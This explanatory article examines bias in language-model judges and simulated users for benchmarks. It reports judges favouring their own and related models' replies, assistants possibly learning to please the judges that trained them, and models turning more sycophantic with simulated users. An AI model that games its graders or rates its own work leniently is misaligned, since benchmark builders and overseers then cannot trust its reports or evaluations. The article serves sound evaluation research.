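Suppose three models are equally good and each always comes first on its own test, with no ties. On a fair test, each would have an average rank of 2, so a rank of 1 on its own test is an advantage of one place. But another model always comes first on each of the other two tests, so its average rank there is 2.5, and the formula gives a bias of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If the three models are about equally biased, the real advantage is therefore roughly two-thirds of the reported one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows self-preference relative to peers, not the distance from the truth. The overstatement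 would shrink with more models.

Ties also distort the comparison between models. Claude's test seems to have produced the most ties, which improves all the ranks on it, including Claude's own. One correction is to subtract the average of the three ranks on each test before comparing tests. The bias then stays at about −0.26 for Gemini, grows from −0.29 to −0.40 for GPT and shrinks from −0.55 to −0.44 for Claude. All three models still favour themselves, but Claude's bias is now close to GPT's.

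Translation is also an unusual task because the prompt largely determines what a good reply contains, whereas a chat prompt leaves much more open. For example, a model that tends to write requests for tidy explanations may be unusually good at giving them, and a translation test wouldn't reveal that advantage.

A builder could measure this advantage by having several models write the user's side of English conversations, having all of them reply, and asking people to grade the replies without knowing which model wrote what. If a model ranked higher whenever it had written the user's messages, the prompts would be the likely cause.

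## What happens when the judge is related to the candidate?

A judge that is also a candidate tends to rank its own replies higher than other judges rank them. It often ranks related models higher too, including models trained on its output. But much of what earlier studies measured as self-preference came from judges missing the kinds of mistakes they make themselves, and the preference that remains varies widely between judges.

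### Merit and favour

A judge that prefers its own replies may be right to do so. Suppose careful human graders would choose a model's reply over a rival's on 70 of 100 prompts, and the model, acting as judge, chooses its own reply on 75. Its own-win rate is 75 percent, but 70 of those percentage points reflect better replies.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4 percent of comparisons. That figure overstates its bias, because the eight judges together put its answers first 69.3 percent of the time, so most of those wins were deserved. Qwen3.8-27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8 percent of comparisons but still ranked it higher than the other judges did.

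Zheng and colleagues compared judges with human voters in 2023 but had too little data to identify a bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the causes that two papers proposed in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, which a model's own text usually has. If so, a judge could prefer its own text without recognising it.

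Later studies mostly use one of two methods to tell whether a judge is biased towards its own replies or those replies are better. Some look only at replies known to be worse than the alternative, so a judge's vote for its own reply can't be deserved. Others compare the grades that different judges give the same reply.

### Mistakes that a judge can't see

Even a vote for a wrong reply doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that failed a question may judge every answer to it badly. Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating four earlier studies with an extra comparison.

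They took questions on which the judge's own reply was worse than a reference model's reply, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's reply with one by another model that had also lost to the reference. The estimate of favouritism is the average of

P(judge votes for its own losing reply) − P(judge votes for another model's losing reply)

If the judge is merely confused by the question, the two probabilities should be about equal. These are some of the results:

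| Judge and test | Average vote for its own losing reply | Excess over another model's losing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, chatbot prompts | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, the extra comparison accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The judges were about as uncertain when voting on their own replies as on another model's, which is consistent with the questions being hard for them.

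The reduction varied widely between judges, though. On a set of mathematics problems, the reported average reduction was 98.76 percent, but Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points, down from 54. The average is so high because some judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers. Each of these judges counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent, which offsets the smaller reductions for judges that still favour themselves. A benchmark usually has only one or a few judges, so its builder needs the figures for those judges rather than the average.

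The result also doesn't make self-grading fair. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with five questions that both get wrong. One of them is also the judge. It passes every right answer and catches 90 percent of wrong answers to questions it can answer itself, but only half of the wrong answers to questions it can't.

| | Judge's own replies | Rival's replies |
|---|---|---|
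| Right answers passed | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers passed, on questions the judge fails | 10 of 20 | 2.5 of 5 |
| Wrong answers passed, on questions the judge can answer | – | 1.5 of 15 |
| Score | 90 | 84 |

This judge treats everyone's wrong answers alike, so the test by Roytburg and colleagues would find no favouritism. It still wins by six points because all of its own mistakes are on questions it can't judge. A verified reference answer or a more capable judge would help here, but disguising the author wouldn't.

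Asking the judge to reason step by step before voting does not reliably help either. In the repeated experiments, it reduced the excess for some judges but increased it for several Qwen models.

### Criteria that a program can check

Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges favor their own work even when the right verdict is a matter of fact. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was whether the code passed one hidden test. The judge had to decide by reading the code, and the researchers could check its verdict by running the code.

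Twelve models wrote programs and judged all of them. For each judge, the bias measure is

share of its own failures that it wrongly passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.83 for Qwen3 235B.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. The two figures are compatible because the ratio compares error rates, not the number of errors. Suppose a model's code fails 100 of 5,000 hidden tests. If the model, acting as judge, wrongly passes 20 percent of its own failures and 1 percent of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 20, but its score rises by only 0.4 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B was right 77 percent of the time, so it could distort a ranking far more, even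 with a ratio of almost exactly 1.

Mistakes by a model that programs well may also be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and 0 in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120B, it fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of that model's result. On IFEval, a test with simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

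The paper also includes a comparison close to the one Roytburg and colleagues recommend, using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical chats with criteria written by people. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own replies 1.46 times as often as Claude's. Since both models had failed the same criteria, question difficulty can't easily explain the difference. However, HealthBench has no program to determine the correct verdicts, and the study used the majority vote of five other models instead.

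Pombal and colleagues also measured self-preference on HealthBench. They subtracted each candidate's reference score from the score a judge gave it, then corrected for how generous the judge was overall. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The Llama models showed no clear preference. The effect on a ranking depends on the rival, because GPT-5 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 2.0 points and lowered Gemma 3 27B's by 2.6. GPT-5 therefore gained 2.6 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 7.3 on Gemma 3 27B.

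Self-preference was greater for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. This is a problem for dialogue benchmarks, which are largely about communication. Self-preference was also greater for negative criteria, which describe something a reply should not do. Judges favoured themselves considerably more when they compared two replies directly, as in MT-Bench, than when they checked a list of criteria.

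One remedy is to drop criteria on which several judges disagree. This reduced the bias on IFEval and needs no human labels. But judges can disagree because a criterion is subjective, not only because it is unclear. A dialogue benchmark that dropped every disputed criterion might keep "mentions the date of the appointment" and lose "responds kindly to the bad news".

### The same answer under different judges

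Most conversation has no verifiable right answer, so researchers have to compare judges with one another. Ansari and colleagues used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, then ranked the eight anonymous answers to each question. The bias measure is

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

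If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third, the bias is 2 places. Every model favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average:

| Judge | Average rank of its answers | How often it preferred its own answer | Places it raised its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | 1.24 |
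| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Opus had little room to show more bias. The other judges already ranked its answers around second, so Opus could raise them by only about one place.

As with the measure used by Xu and colleagues, bias in the other models makes the average too high. With eight judges, the correction is small. A judge that moves its own answer up one place moves the other seven down by an average of a seventh of a place, so the true average is seven-eighths of 1.22, or about 1.07 places.

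This design can't distinguish favouritism from shared blind spots. A model that has learned an outdated dosage will give it in its answer and then rank that answer highly. Only experts could say which judge was right, and the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete.

In the study's experiment on conversations, the eight models played doctors in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The patient was a Mistral model that was neither a candidate nor a judge. The judges then ranked the doctors' side of the conversations, cut to two, four, six or eight messages. They raised their own conversations by 0.53 to 0.62 places, about half as much as in the single-answer test, and conversation length made no clear difference.

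### Does it help to hide the author's name?

The judges in the medical study were biased even though they didn't know who had written the answers. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Something in the answers themselves must therefore have caused most of it, so hiding names isn't enough to prevent it.

Chae and colleagues looked for the cause of self-preference using a task that involved no writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of them gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. The average preference was 0.003 points after the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the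 judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

The selections still differed by model, since a simple classifier could identify the right model out of ten 50.7 percent of the time. Judges therefore didn't favour their own choices of material, which suggests that the bias in other studies comes from wording, formatting or the quality of the reasoning. But choosing from a list is very different from conversation, and a model's preferences in story elements may be too weak to affect its ratings.

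In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues attached labels to the selections, some of them false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's "own selection" than when attributed to "another language model". This seems to contradict the medical study, where naming the authors slightly reduced the bias, possibly because "your own" is unambiguous, while a model may not recognize its own product name. Builders should still hide both kinds of label, since doing so has no downside, but they shouldn't expect it to remove much self-preference.

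Some judges appear to be biased against their own replies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of equally good replies. They counted how often a judge chose its own reply in both possible orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given reply in both orders when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured other models' replies and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply in both orders in 74.1 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3 percent, compared with a baseline of 42.2 percent.

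These results depend on how replies are judged to be equally good. Yang and colleagues matched replies by their average score from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.658. If those two models rate Claude's replies higher than Claude does, the method will match Claude's replies with ones that Claude rates higher, and Claude will seem to disfavour its own. Human raters agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8 percent of a set of difficult pairs, so the matching is reasonable but far from exact.

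The same paper offers a simple remedy for judges with a strong bias in either direction. The judge compares two replies on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, and the reply that wins on most of these criteria wins overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

### Favour for relatives

A builder can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge that isn't being tested, but the judge may still belong to the same model family as a candidate. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference in four older open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They used 194 prompts from existing chatbot tests, six pairings of families, two orders of presentation and four judges, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text.

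A natural way to measure a judge's family preference is to compare its support for its own family with its support for the other three. Support is the share of comparisons a candidate wins, with ties counting as half. But this comparison mixes bias with quality, because a judge from a strong family will support that family more often even if it is perfectly fair. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate fixed and ask whether it gets more support from its relative than from the other three judges:

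| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Flawed measure: one judge, different candidates | Corrected measure: one candidate, different judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The flawed measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's replies were the best and Yi's the worst. With the corrected measure, the two have the same bias.

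We can write a judge's support for a candidate as 0.5 + b + γ, where b is how far the candidate's quality is above or below average and γ is any extra support from this particular judge. With four families, the flawed measure equals 4/3 × (b + γ) for the judge's own family, while the corrected measure equals 4/3 × γ, which doesn't depend on the candidate's quality.

On average, a candidate got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge related to it than from the other judges. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard, was 1.09 points. The scales differ, but a 6.7-point bias could plausibly change the order of close candidates.

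Quality differences don't seem to explain the family effect. Two human annotators agreed on the better reply, or on a tie, for 266 of 400 pairs. When the researchers added those verdicts to their statistical model, the effect hardly changed.

Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. On average, the judges gave each token of a relative's reply about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other replies, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 instead of 4. Accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61 percent. That doesn't prove that predictable text causes the preference, because related models may also share standards for a good reply, which would make the text both more predictable and more highly rated. Pombal and colleagues found some self-preference even among the replies most predictable to the judges, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole cause.

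Not all judges favor models from their own family. On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed the failures of its relative gpt-oss-120B 1.37 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratios for the two Llama 4 models were below 0.8, meaning they were stricter with each other than with unrelated models.

### Swapping the order of the replies

In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the order of the two replies mattered more than whether the judge and candidate came from the same model family. The judges chose the first reply 77.8 percent of the time, and swapping the replies changed the winner in 55.4 percent of cases. Models show a similar bias in multiple-choice tests, where they prefer certain answer letters.

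Gemma's two verdicts conflicted in 78.8 percent of cases, which is more than uncertainty alone can produce. If a judge picks the reply it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. If it instead picks the first reply with probability q, regardless of content, they conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which can approach 100 percent. Gemma's rate is about what we would expect from a judge of this second kind that picks the first reply 88 percent of the time.

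The standard way to cancel the advantage of coming first is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This also discards any real preference in those pairs and can make family bias look smaller. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the family effect was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. Swapping the order therefore doesn't remove family preference, though the larger figure isn't a better estimate, because some judges contribute many more consistent pairs than others.

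### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges so that no single judge decides the result. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different families. The ratio of wrongful passes fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, where the bias was already small, the panel made no significant difference for any single model.

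The remaining 4.18 may mostly reflect how hard GPT-5's mistakes were to spot. The same panel had a ratio of 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B's programs. The four judges from other families had no obvious reason to be biased against Gemma, so its mistakes were probably easier to spot. Even if that explains the panel's ratio, GPT-5 on its own was still about five times as lenient toward its own failures as the panel was.

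Judges on a panel share mistakes, just as models that check answer keys do. Even on criteria that every candidate had failed, the five judges agreed more often than chance would predict, so they wrongly passed many of the same ones. Awuni and colleagues cite Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that a diverse panel can outperform a single judge, but also Kohli's (2026) paper on correlated errors, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. In the experiments by Pombal and colleagues, the accuracy of the panel's members mattered more than the number of model families.

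The make-up of a panel also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of all four families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates. The winner changed in 18.5 percent of comparisons. Family preference caused only part of this, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of the winners.

A balanced panel of judges is roughly fair only to candidates from the model families it includes, because a candidate from any other family has no related judge on the panel. A mix of generators has the same limitation.

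Builders can avoid this by excluding judges related to the candidates. For a comparison between Qwen and Llama, only the Gemma and Yi judges would vote, so the same judges would assess both replies. Exclusion is harder when judges score each reply separately, because every candidate then has a different set of judges. If a candidate's relative is unusually strict, excluding it raises that candidate's average, as happened to Claude in the peer examination by Bai and colleagues. The builders would first have to put all the judges' scores on a common scale.

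### Candidates that learned from the judge

Excluding judges from the same model family as the candidate still leaves candidates that were trained on the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage*, by Li and colleagues, gave the resulting bias its name. The candidate learns the judge's preferences from its training data, and the judge then rewards it for showing them.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote replies to the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B were trained on each set of replies. Each copy is a student, and the model that wrote its training data is its teacher. Two students of different teachers then answered prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and both teachers judged which answers were better.

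For each student, Li and colleagues average the win rates given by the two teachers, then calculate the percentage by which its own teacher's figure exceeds that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' percentages. If two students are equally good, and each wins 60 percent of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40 percent according to the other, the average is 50 percent. Each student's own teacher puts it 10 points above that, so the leakage score is 10/50, or 20 percent.

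With Mistral students, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures only how much two teachers disagree as judges, so the last result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama were fair. If they like the same style, both could favour both students over a third model without raising the score.

Li and colleagues then varied the tie between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting point:

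| Tie between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is itself a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer is itself a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

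The bias was therefore almost as strong after an extra generation of training, and which model a candidate was trained on mattered more than its brand name. A rule against judges from the candidate's own family would miss the strongest ties in this table, because a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's replies belongs to a different family from its judge.

The score also depends on how the student is trained. The scores above come from training the student to imitate whole replies. When the student instead trained on the teacher's choices between two replies, the score was 5.2 percent. The score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. Many developers mix data from several sources, so the bias in commercial models could be smaller than in these experiments.

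The judges weren't knowingly rewarding their students. When asked to identify their own student's replies, they did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task, however, picked the right student out of three 82.4 percent of the time. Rewriting the replies to neutralise their style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. This agrees with the evidence from Chae and colleagues that self-preference depends on the judge having text to evaluate.

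Evidence from a real leaderboard is much weaker. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2.0, whose leaderboard ranks three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human votes do. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so leakage is a plausible cause. But with only three versions of one model, we can't rule out other causes, such as different prompts.

Because most developers don't disclose their training data, builders often can't tell which judges to exclude. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to correct the judge's verdicts, using human-labelled comparisons in which one reply came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's reply than wrongly rejected it. The uncorrected difference was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 with special instructions to the judge and 18.7 with paraphrased replies, even though rewriting had helped in the other experiment.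 Estimating the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting its scores reduced the difference to 7.3. To check whether such an adjustment has worked on a new benchmark, a builder would still need people to grade a sample of the replies.

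## What changes when the test is a conversation with a simulated user?

A simulated user writes its messages during the test, so the benchmark's builder fixes only the starting point. No two candidates face exactly the same text, and nobody can check all the messages in advance.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop. The simulated user writes a message using its writing style, the conversation so far and private information that the candidate doesn't have. Without that information, the two would have nothing to discuss. The candidate replies, and they continue until a stopping rule ends the exchange. A rater then grades the conversation or its result.

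In an invented example, a simulated user is told that its kettle arrived with a cracked lid, that it wants a refund and not a replacement, and that it should give the order number only if asked. One candidate asks for the order number and receives it. Another offers a replacement, which the user turns down. The user's second message therefore differs between the two candidates, and from then on they are taking different tests.

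Benchmarks differ in when they end the conversation. Gong and colleagues allow ten turns and stop early after two consecutive reports that the user's goal has been achieved. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the candidate plays a doctor who can question a simulated patient and order tests for up to 32 turns. The candidate finishes by recording a diagnosis. Clinicians wrote the 333 cases, and GPT-5.4-mini plays the patients.

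Builders accept the extra complications because a test with fixed text would miss differences like the one in *KlinikeBench*. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 63.9 percent of the diagnoses right when it received the patient's details all at once, but only 29.4 percent when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation.

### Agreement with human ratings

For *SimulatorArena*, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine models, which either tutored them in maths or helped them write a document. They rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users with the same nine models and rated the results. Dou and colleagues sorted the ratings into 27 groups, by model and by difficulty or document type, and compared the simulated ratings with the human ones.

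When GPT-4o had only the task and an instruction to act as the user, the Spearman correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Its tutoring messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for people. Adding a profile of a particular person raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacted, such as their message length and how they gave feedback. For writing, the best profile also covered their knowledge, preferences and writing style. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while one with a person cost $5 to $7.

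Two features of the experiment may make the simulated users look better than they are. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the person's real conversation with a candidate. If a bad tutor forced someone to keep correcting it, the profile might describe a person who often pushes back, which would give the simulation a clue about the tutor's quality. On the writing task, people rated all the models about equally except two weak Phi-3 models, so much of the correlation may come from the simulated users recognising that those two were weak.

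Dou and colleagues then used their best simulated users to rank 18 models. On the writing task, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality. The evidence that simulated users can separate weak models from good ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can rank the good ones.

### An easier partner than a person

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) summarises research linking simulated users' long, polite messages to models' tendency to fall back into the assistant's role even when told to play someone else.

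These habits make the candidate's task easier. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent on τ-bench, which has airline and retail tasks. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with real people as customers and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The agent's success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. It was lower with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the complex instructions.

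The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two agents were tested with different simulated customers, the resulting gap could be mistaken for a difference in ability.

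Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by running each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. On tasks where GPT-4o had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with participants from the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people. The way the tasks were selected partly explains the first difference, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth try, but it can't easily explain the second.

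The simulated customer was a better stand-in for some groups than for others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, where the last column is the average gap between the success rates with people and with the simulated customer across the difficulty levels:

| Participants | Success rate with people | Average gap from the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
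| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success rates did not differ to a statistically significant degree between countries, but they did between the two American groups once the researchers included older participants. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1 percent for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, although only 22 people were in the latter group. A benchmark with one simulated customer would not reveal this disparity.

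Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 percent of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves. Simulated customers therefore mostly expose mistakes in carrying out clear requests. They are less useful for testing how a candidate handles a customer who has misunderstood something.

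*PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated with simulated users than with real ones, partly because the simulated users wrote differently. A safety test with simulated users could therefore overstate or understate how often real users would encounter a behaviour.

A simulated user may also accept an answer that a person would question, which can end the conversation too early. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied a narrow version of this decision. They compared simulated users with people who had seen the beginning of an AI system's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the question up. For college mathematics, people relied on the answer 90.1 percent of the time when the wording was confident and 14.6 percent when it was hesitant. The best simulated user missed the human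 rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for always predicting the overall human average. All the models tested were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

### Passing as human and matching human vocabulary

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how human a simulated user seems, regardless of how well the candidate does. It uses 795 real conversations from four public datasets. A model summarised each user's goal, and six language models played the user. The assistant saw the original conversation so that the new one would follow the same course.

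A judge model produces three of the scores. It rates how closely the simulated user resembles the real one, chooses which of two conversations has the human user, and decides whether the simulated user meets a list of criteria for realism. Three further scores measure vocabulary. One of them takes every run of 50 words, calculates the share that are distinct, and averages the shares. Each vocabulary figure m then becomes

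z = (m − μ)/σ

where μ is the average for real users and σ is their standard deviation. If real users average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a simulated user at 0.90 has a z of 2. Its vocabulary is too varied, and the best possible z is 0.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet seemed the most human to the judge on all four datasets, but Claude's vocabulary was generally more varied than people's. GPT-4o matched human vocabulary better but seemed less human. On QULAC, a dataset of short clarifying exchanges, every simulated user had a less varied vocabulary than people did.

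A simulated user in a benchmark must pursue the right goal as well as pass as human. On ClariQ, another dataset with clarifying questions, Hathidara and colleagues replaced the description of the user's goal with a topic of three to eight words. Claude's score for passing as human rose from 0.620 to 0.838, but its similarity to the real user fell from 0.213 to 0.189. Its messages sounded more natural but reflected less closely what that user had wanted.

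Claude 4 Sonnet was both the judge in the main experiment and one of the simulated users, so self-preference may have raised its scores as a user. When GPT-4o played the user, its similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and was highest when GPT-4o was also the judge. However, Claude's similarity ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings in a wider check, with Spearman correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7.

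### Training an assistant with a simulated user

Another way to judge a simulated user is to train an assistant with it and see whether people like the result. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared a model told to play a user with one fine-tuned on real users' messages. They trained separate copies of a small Qwen assistant with each simulated user. Two judge models scored the training conversations, and each copy learned to get higher scores.

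The same judges then scored the assistants in new conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Assistant | With the role-playing user | With the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

In the human study, 283 people chatted with pairs of assistants about writing tasks and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 percent of the time against the original, which is no clear improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 percent against the original and 57.3 percent against the other trained assistant.

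A benchmark that used the role-playing user would therefore have shown a 20-point gain that people didn't notice. It would also have scored the two trained assistants almost equally, although people preferred one of them. Their scores were further apart with the fine-tuned user, but the assistant trained on role-play still scored 12 points above the original. The assistants may have learned to write replies that these judges score highly, since the same judges had guided their training, and a more realistic user can't correct for that.

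Using a larger model for the role-playing user didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned user model did. A stronger model therefore won't necessarily play a more useful user.

### Using more than one simulated user

Testing every candidate with several simulated users shows how much the scores depend on the simulator, but the simulators may all be wrong in the same way. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries. Fifty-eight percent of the variance in their errors was common to all six, so agreement between them did not prove that they were right.

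About two-thirds of that shared error was the same for every country and cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Error from simulated customers might also cancel out when we compare candidates, though this is only an analogy because the study covers survey answers. If simulated customers make every candidate look ten points better, the ranking stays the same. The ranking may be wrong if some candidates cope much better than others with the vague or impatient people that the simulation leaves out.

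Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing candidates broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The builders can then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions still hold.

### When a relative of the candidate plays the user

A simulated user could help a candidate model related to it by phrasing requests in ways the candidate handles well, or by understanding the candidate's questions more easily. If the same model also grades the conversations, self-preference may add to this advantage. Benchmark builders have mostly checked the grading rather than the simulated user.

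*ProactBench* (2026) tests whether models offer help that the user didn't ask for. GPT-5.4 plans the conversations, plays the user and grades the result. GPT-5.5 came first with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but when Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 graded instead, both put Qwen3.5-397B first overall. This check changed only the judge. GPT-5.4 had still planned the conversations and played the user. Gong and colleagues also replaced only the judge.

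In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) test AI agents on tasks that include 38 professional consultations. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the client and grades the candidates, and it is also a candidate itself. They reran three candidates with GPT-5.4 and then Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, and Opus stayed first each time. It led by 2.6 points with its own model in those roles, 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini. This is some evidence that Opus doesn't gain a large advantage from being tested by its own model, but changing both roles together could hide effects that cancel each other out.

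| Benchmark | Plays the user | Grades open-ended replies | Candidates with a tie to those models | What the builders varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimulatorArena* (Dou and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Both models themselves, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | User and grader, with a self-bias check for the grader only |
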